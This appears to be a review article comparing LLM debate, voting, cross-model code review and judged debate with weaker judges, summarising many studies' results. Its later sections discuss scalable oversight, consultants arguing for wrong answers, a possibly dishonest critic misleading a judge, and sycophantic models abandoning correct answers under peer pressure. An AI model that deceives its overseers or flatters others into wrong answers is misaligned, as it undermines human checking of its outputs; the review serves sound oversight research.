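Almost all of these grids measure error detection but not repair. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair in a much smaller grid of two models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

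| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13, so in that pairing a critic from another family did more harm than good. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs, repairing 21 and breaking 6, although self-review is the pairing to avoid, judging by the detection grids.

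The final pass rate depended mostly on the reviewer. It was about 90% when Claude reviewed and about 84% when GPT-5.5 did, regardless of which model wrote the first draft. The reviewers seem to have brought each program to roughly the level they could reach themselves, much as critics in earlier experiments may have passed on their own solutions.

Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5's work rather than the reverse. But with Claude as reviewer, the pair cost $0.44 per problem and passed 104 problems, while Claude writing alone cost $0.23 per problem and passed 106.

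## Debates compared with voting at equal cost

A group debate uses computation that could instead go toward generating many independent answers and taking a vote on them. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which is the better use.

### The first results

Du and colleagues ran most of their debates with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. On the reasoning tasks they also tried a vote among three answers:

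| Task | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not reported | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not reported | 73.8% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | not reported | 45.2% |

Debate came first every time. It beat the vote by almost 13 points in arithmetic but by only four on GSM8K, a gap about the size of the uncertainty in either figure. Du and colleagues also found questions on which every copy started with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. A vote among the first answers can't do that, so these cases are the best reason to think debate might offer more than voting does.

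However, the vote used only three answers, while three models debating for two rounds produce six, or nine if the opening answers don't count as a round. Huang and colleagues made this objection the same year. In their test, debate did slightly better than a vote among three answers and clearly worse than a vote among as many answers as the debate had produced. They concluded that the improvement came from having several answers to choose from, not from the models correcting one another.

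### Giving the vote a fair share

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* (August 2025) left the advantage with debate. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the vote counted only those five answers. Two rounds of debate brought the total to fifteen answers, and five rounds to thirty. These are some of the results, with a final vote after each debate:

| Model and test | One answer | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote, no debate |
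|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven tests | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of seven tests | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

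In the arithmetic row, the models were less accurate after reading one another's working than one model alone. If five models are each right 81% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three will be right on about 95% of the sums. Voting without debate did even better than that, probably because wrong answers seldom match, so a correct answer can win with only two votes.

Debate did lead by one to three points on the multiple-choice medical and common-sense questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored almost the same on GSM8K with either method (94.0% after two rounds of debate, 94.3% with voting).

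The researchers then tested two new debate rules. In one, a model keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round, and in the other, a model adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each rule raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still a little below the plain vote. The changes that helped without an answer key were therefore those that made debate more like voting.

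### Nine votes against three models in three rounds

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) describes a much larger comparison, with 23 open models that have between 0.6 and 109 billion weights. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The averages over all the models were:

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
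|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Arithmetic was so easy for most of these models that it could not distinguish the methods. On the other three tests, debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer, close to the gain Du and colleagues had found on exam questions. Voting among nine answers gave the same gain on two of those tests and a larger one on CommonsenseQA.

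Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models' answers were repeatedly fed back to one another as input. Debate took only 1.6 times as long, since a model processes input much faster than it generates text. Whether a comparison is equal therefore depends on whether it counts answers, tokens or running time, and counting answers favors debate the most.

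There is no obvious way to vote on biographies of computer scientists, so the researchers pooled the factual claims from nine independent drafts. Of the claims that judges could verify, 64.6% were correct, compared with 55.6% after debate. Some of that gap comes from the pooling, because one bad draft has less effect among nine.

The team also found two technical faults that could have decided the result. A debate's transcript grows with each round, and when it filled the context window, the model returned an empty answer, which counted as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on the science test GPQA with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. Before the team corrected this, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points across all comparisons. Afterwards, it trailed by less than 0.1 points.

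The other fault favoured debate. A default setting cut off some reasoning models after about 4,000 tokens, which hurt the independent answers to GPQA's hard questions more than the debates. Debate led by 3.2 points under that limit and trailed by 0.6 after the team raised it. Each fault alone had a larger effect than the real difference between the methods, so it is worth checking how older comparisons handled both limits.

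### Mixed teams

Models from different companies share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, so a mixed team should disagree more. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, when the majority was wrong after the first round, debate overturned its answer 63.7% of the time in mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical models.

Extra votes also overturn wrong majorities, so those percentages alone don't show that debate works better than voting. Suppose a model chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time. If the majority of three votes is wrong, adding six independent votes will correct it about 49% of the time. The figure would be lower on questions where the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Comparing debate with voting would require the overturn rate for nine votes, which the paper doesn't report.

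Eighty mixed teams of three models averaged 88.4% accuracy after debating and 89.4% when each model cast three votes instead. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Debate beat voting by 0.4 points in teams made up only of strong models. Among the larger teams, debate clearly won in only one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU in teams of five that included the weakest model twice.

Mixing models was still worthwhile. On some knowledge tests, teams of weak and mid-level models beat their best member by more than ten points, though they did so more often by voting than by debating.

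Rounds after the first hardly help either. In ten of the mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after the models had read one another's answers once, then stayed within half a percentage point of that through five rounds. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy tended to rise slightly as they added models and fall slightly as they added rounds of discussion before the vote.

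### Taking the other models away

Voting removes both the exchange and the chance to revise. To separate the two, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, kept the revision and took away only the exchange. Ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and then voted, under three conditions:

- **Debate:** each copy saw its nine peers' answers with a short extract of their reasoning.
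- **Self-correction:** each copy saw only its own previous answer.
- **Unrelated reasoning:** each copy saw its peers' reasoning about different problems.

They used GSM-Hard, which puts awkwardly large numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult exam subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
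|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows and used only 30% to 45% as many tokens. Llama's differences could be due to chance. Oddly, Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to other problems than after reading solutions to the one it was working on. Some of the solutions to other problems may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that debate works because the arguments are relevant.

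"Self-correction" in these results means that ten models revise their answers separately and then vote. Much of its advantage over a single answer may come from the vote, so the results don't conflict with the earlier finding that models are bad at correcting themselves.

The program also cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, before showing it to the other debaters. Hard physics problems often need more than that. The test therefore covers small models exchanging brief summaries, and a longer exchange between better models might have turned out differently.

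### Where debate comes out ahead

The best evidence on the other side comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They estimated each method's running time, including the time spent reading transcripts, and tried many settings for each. These are the best results for Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using at most about twenty times the computation of a single answer:

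| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 models, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In a mixture of agents, several models write answers, the next layer of models combines those answers into new ones, and a single model writes the final version. The main difference from debate is that no model keeps a record of earlier layers, so the text each model reads doesn't keep growing.

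Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the cost of one answer. Above that, debate was more efficient than voting if it used more models than rounds. Voting stopped improving after about ten answers and debate after about four models, while the mixture was still improving at the largest budget.

A lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions out of 1,000. Each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly three points, though comparing the methods question by question would be more precise, since they all answered the same questions. Picking the best of several settings also tends to inflate a method's score, and debate had two settings to vary, while voting had one. The researchers argue that the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison because it also appeared on a second benchmark. That seems reasonable for the mixture of agents, but debate's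 lead is small enough to be doubtful.

The choice of settings could explain part of the disagreement with *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Wunderlich and colleagues' best debate had two rounds, but the main comparison with nine votes used three, and the third round added almost nothing. Their model was also larger than most of the 23 models. Neither study settles what happens with the strongest current models. Wunderlich and colleagues tested no reasoning models and leave that question for later work.

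Their comparison of small and large models matters more for anyone with a fixed budget. No method raised Llama 3.1 8B above 53%, even when it used more computation than one answer from the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Adding weak models to a strong group could also lower the score. A mixture of three large models and two small ones scored 67.5%, while a mixture of only the three large ones scored 70.1%.

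In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited each method to 960 tokens of generated text per question, whether the method was one answer, three votes or a debate between two models. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts.

| Test and model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
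| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate beat the vote in two of the four rows, but neither win is convincing. In the last row, voting did far worse than a single answer, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a temperature setting that made Ministral's arithmetic unreliable. In the first row, both methods had the same limit, but debates on MuSiQue typically used 422 to 518 tokens while the votes used 26 to 117, so many more votes would have fit.

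Their breakdown of Llama's results on MuSiQue is more useful. When all three votes differed, debate was right 35% of the time and the vote only 16%. That makes sense, because three different answers give no majority. When at least two votes agreed, debate changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

This suggests saving compute by taking three votes and debating only if they all differ. This rule scored 1.3 points higher for Llama and 1.7 points higher for Ministral than the best other method for each model. Both gains could be due to chance, and nobody checked whether a few more votes would have done as well on the same questions.

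The rule misses most of the cases where debate would help. Hu and colleagues say the three votes were unanimous and wrong in 66% of those cases, but their table puts the share at 36%, or 17 of the 47 Llama answers that debate corrected. The share reaches 66% only if it includes the 14 cases where two of the three votes agreed on a wrong answer. Either way, the votes provide no way to distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

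### What a hostile instruction changes

Du and colleagues only asked their debaters to take the other answers into account. Debate might do more if the models had to oppose one another. Qian tested the effect of such an instruction using 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Two or three models each chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it, then replied to one another for four or five turns. On every turn, Qian either told a model to look for common ground (friendly), gave it no extra instruction (neutral), or told it to test the other position hard and not agree without a substantive reason (hostile).

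The groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or GPT-5.6 Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Qian measured five things:

1. **Stated agreement.** Depending on the group, models said they strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, and in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones.
2. **The text of the reply.** A judge model from another company, which saw neither the label nor the instruction, gave the same rating as the model itself 82% to 92% of the time. The hostile replies therefore did contain more disagreement.
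3. **Changes of answer after a turn.** In debates between two models, a model switched its answer in 4% to 5% of turns.
4. **Confidence.** The two open models gave the answer they already held a probability above 90% on average, and it barely moved during a turn.
5. **Changes over the whole debate.** The final choice was the same as the first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

The hostile instruction changed how the models talked but barely changed their answers. Without any instruction about tone, the models strongly agreed with most of what they read, so in many of these debates they may have had little to disagree about. In that case, a low rate of switching answers would not show whether the models were stubborn.

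Qian dealt with this by secretly telling one model to oppose whatever the other had just written. Of the opposed models' replies, 76% leaned towards disagreement, compared with 26% in the ordinary debates. They changed their answers only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%. After the forced opposition, Qwen's rating of the reasons in its own earlier paragraph fell from about 6.8 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, while Inkling's rating hardly moved.

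These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether hostility makes a group more accurate. It does show that frequent disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that the models have reconsidered anything.

Giving each debater a character seems to lower accuracy on questions with right answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three debaters with nearly identical characters scored 4 to 7 points lower on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA than debaters with none. Very different characters lowered scores slightly less, so variety wasn't the problem. Stronger models' scores fell less when they were given characters.

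### Giving up right answers

On questions with right answers, models change their answers much more readily, and often for the worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that accuracy can fall as a debate goes on because models abandon correct answers under pressure from other models. This happened even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

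In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied the same failure as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. They measured, among other things, how often a model gives up a correct position during a disagreement. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

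In Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups of ten, 90% of Qwen's copies agreed on an answer after debating on MMLU-Hard, compared with 82% after self-correction, although the debating groups were less accurate. A copy adopted its peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. That rate alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the most common answer is often right. When copies saw only two peers instead of nine, the rate was still 77%.

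Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that Qwen's copies abandoned 12.9% of their right answers during the debates and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. These percentages apply to different numbers of answers, so the net effect depends on how many were right at the start. If 57% were right, which is what Qwen scored alone, corrections add 8.1 points and lost answers take away 7.4, a net gain of less than one point. At 59% the two cancel out. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the changes constructive and blame the final vote for the group's poor result, but a net change this small is roughly what the theorem in *Debate or Vote* predicts for debates in which arguments carry no information.

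Ministral failed in a different way on GSM-Hard. It changed 70% of its correct answers after receiving its peers' responses, but it followed the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreement within the group fell. The extra text, rather than the majority's answer, seems to have caused the changes. The two models would therefore need different fixes, such as hiding the count of answers from Qwen and shortening Ministral's input.

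To measure how many correct answers the debate lost, the paper also reports how often at least one of the ten copies was right when the group was not. With Ministral on MMLU-Hard, for example, at least one copy was right on 81% of questions, while the group was right on 62%. Such gaps exaggerate the loss on multiple-choice tests, because ten copies guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time, with no way to tell which copy was right.

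Excessive agreeableness also shows up when models vote. When Kaesberg and colleagues let each model approve any number of answers, 59% of the discussions ended without a decision because the models tended to approve everything. To counter this, they reduced contact between models. Having every model draft its own answer before reading the others raised accuracy by up to 3.3%, and limiting communication more strictly raised it by up to 7.4%.

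In 2023, Du and colleagues also described their models as relatively agreeable. Prompts that made the models rely more on their own answers led to longer debates and better results. But a prompt can also make a model more likely to abandon its answer. Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to give a reason its answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change it. On the 127 questions where its three votes had been unanimous, it changed its answer every time, although about half of the original answers were right. They caution that the wording of the reply format may have caused this.

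Qian's experiment, in which models kept their answers, differs in several ways from the experiments here, in which models conformed. Qian used recent models that reason before each reply, while the evidence of conformity comes mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Qian's models faced one opponent, whereas a model in a group of ten sees a clear majority. Survey questions, unlike mathematics problems, also involve no calculation that a model could doubt. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear whether newer models would also keep a correct answer in mathematics when nine others disagree.

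Qian's transcripts do include some cases of real persuasion. In one, a model switched its answer after its opponent pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the first model had overlooked. Debates between models with the same starting prompt and similar knowledge rarely produce new points like this, so Qian suggests giving the models different information or tools instead of different attitudes.

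## Debates decided by a weaker judge

Researchers study judged debate because people will want to check answers from models that know more than they do. A judge who could work out the answer alone would not need a debate, so the experiments use a judge who is less capable than the debaters or hasn't read a text that the debaters have.

### An easy baseline

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. The comparison goes back to a study in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

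The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If half of the consultant's answers are wrong, the judge is correct 65% of the time. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is right 85% of the time, the same judge is correct 82.5% of the time, even though it still accepts 60% of wrong answers.

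*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that everyday use of a chatbot resembles consultancy, since a person questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer. But a consultant with an assigned side argues for the wrong answer half the time, which a chatbot doesn't normally do. Consultancy with assigned sides therefore tests how a judge copes with an adviser who may be lying. If debate does better than this kind of consultancy, that doesn't show it is better than letting the judge answer alone.

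### A story that only the debaters have read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the arguments. A program marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

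| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both human and model judges were much more accurate with debate than with a single consultant or no help. Hearing one consultant who had read the story raised people's accuracy by 18 points, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half of the time, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10. The model judge gained more from the opponent than from the consultant.

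Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, at least when an opponent can reply. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

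The result is limited because the researchers weakened the judge by hiding the story, and debate recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. The method also depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, often by picking poor quotations.

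### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gains would remain if the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They used nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article that only the debaters could read. The rest covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models were each tested as the judge.

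With a hidden article, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Reading the article was better still, for all four. Without hidden information, the results for the text questions were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

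Debate still beat assigned consultancy on these questions, so anyone who compared only these two methods would have concluded that debate worked well, even though it gave the judge little or no help.

One likely reason is that a mathematics problem already contains all the information needed to solve it, so the judge has to follow reasoning it might not have been able to produce. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, a judge with some practice might do better.

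They then looked only at the cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Those choices were right on 88% of the questions with articles and 84% of the other text questions. The consultant persuaded the judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the corresponding debates, where an opponent had to attack the chosen answer even if it was right, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than in consultancy, and for weaker judges it was often lower.

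### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the obligation to defend an answer that the model didn't choose. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Their version of consultancy is the same but without the critic. This is a much fairer baseline because the proposer still defends its own answer.

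The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. One test had 976 programming problems, and the researchers checked the solutions with hidden test cases. The other was ARC-AGI-2, 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for spotting wrong solutions and for recognising right ones. If three quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43%, because its F1 score for spotting wrong solutions is zero.

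| Debaters / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

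The last two changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairs, debate helped mainly by making the judge approve fewer wrong solutions. With the large Qwen pair, for example, wrong approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts, while wrong rejections hardly changed (3.5% and 3.4%).

The results for the Opus pair look different when compared with a judge that sees only the solution, without any defence of it. In that setting, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions. After one message from the critic, it wrongly rejected 0.8%, but wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. The critic helped this judge mainly by endorsing good solutions to puzzles that the judge often couldn't solve.

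### When the critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the three successes from the two failures. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Debate can fail to help even when checking is easier than solving. All the debaters were better at judging solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. In those two pairs, the judge was already about as good as the critic at judging solutions, so the critiques didn't improve its decisions.

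To measure checking, Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an example. The figures below cover verdicts that turned out to be correct:

| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
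| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

No person checked these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be explained by labelling errors. In one of its debates, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table listing a special case for zero that the code did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In a debate with the large Qwen pair, by contrast, a critic argued that a program accepted some impossible inputs, and the judge confirmed this by constructing a new example.

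Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either one matters by itself. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are very few for establishing a general rule.

Their tables of errors allow another comparison, with a system that drops the judge and simply adopts the critic's verdict. These are the shares of all verdicts that were wrong:

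| Debaters / judge | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, one critique | Judge, full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
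| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% |

In the three successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked nearly as well without running a judge. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, but this experiment doesn't test dishonesty. The critic's instructions for the programming problems described a collaborative review in which both sides could win. A critic instructed to mislead might seriously reduce the accuracy of a judge that follows it so closely.

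In the successful pairs, a single critique did as well as a full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict with either one in 94% to 99% of cases. The critique cost a quarter to a half as much. For the Opus pair, it cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the debate. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that cutting a debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

For the large Qwen pair, debate's gain over consultancy depended heavily on the judge. It fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers removed some instructions from the judge's prompt, including a warning to distrust the proposer's defence. It fell to 3.3 points when the larger Qwen model judged with the original prompt, and to 1.9 points, which could be chance, with both changes. The judge's score stayed between 83% and 85% after debate but rose from 69% to 82% after consultancy. The critic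 may therefore be much less useful to someone who has a better judge.

Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Adding a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer, made no clear difference for the large Qwen pair and made the small pair's judge worse.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a forum post that the same researchers rewrote in June, adds a test in mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. This is compatible with the requirement that the critic be better than the judge if debate works in a middle range, where the judge is weak enough to need help but strong enough to check it. Kenton and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, since debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly but hurt both the weakest judge and the one that matched the debaters.

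### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them in three turns of at most 100 words each. (Opus 4.5 was the weaker judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, so these terms describe a model's place in a pair.)

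Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that aircraft can or cannot reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as competing accounts of American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s. After reading the debate about those statements, they chose again.

The researchers kept the groups with true and false general beliefs roughly equal in size, removing some responses at random where necessary. Balance matters because a debate that makes people change their minds at random will look helpful if most of them start out wrong, and harmful if most start out right. Balance also lets the researchers count both the people the debate corrected and those it misled.

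The study had 507 human participants in five experiments. In its main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. A group that starts below 50% can be expected to drift somewhat towards it, because people who were guessing may guess again. But random switching would have produced about 1.4 corrections for every new mistake, and the actual ratio was nearly five to one.

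After consultancy, the accuracy of 80 other people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. People with sceptical views did about equally well with both.

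With only 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin flip. But in two of Carro and colleagues' other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The final figure is clearly above chance, and the gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the headline result.

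Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over, but this result was not significantly above chance.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also took the answers they had already collected, grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three, and counted their votes. The jurors never met. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised the second figure to 65.3%. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, so these juries were roughly as accurate as majority voting would predict.

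Talking for three to ten minutes after reading the debate did not make groups more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence kept rising.

Juries of language models also gained little from discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. It did help panels of seven that mixed several models and gave each a different character, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and the characters changed together, it isn't clear which raised accuracy.

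### Models as judges of the same debates

The model judges had already learned most of the facts, so Carro and colleagues ran a second version to make some of them initially favor the wrong side. Its system prompt gave half of the judges a true general belief and the other half a false one.

| Judge | Before, no belief given | After | Before, belief given | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
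| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 gained 11 correct answers and Sonnet lost 12, out of nearly 200 judgments each. Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant, although the two changes are almost the same size. Three small open models lost accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance.

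With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, and Gemini's ten-point gain matches the pooled gain for people. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is therefore too broad. The assigned beliefs are also a poor substitute for real ones. The prompt told judges to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

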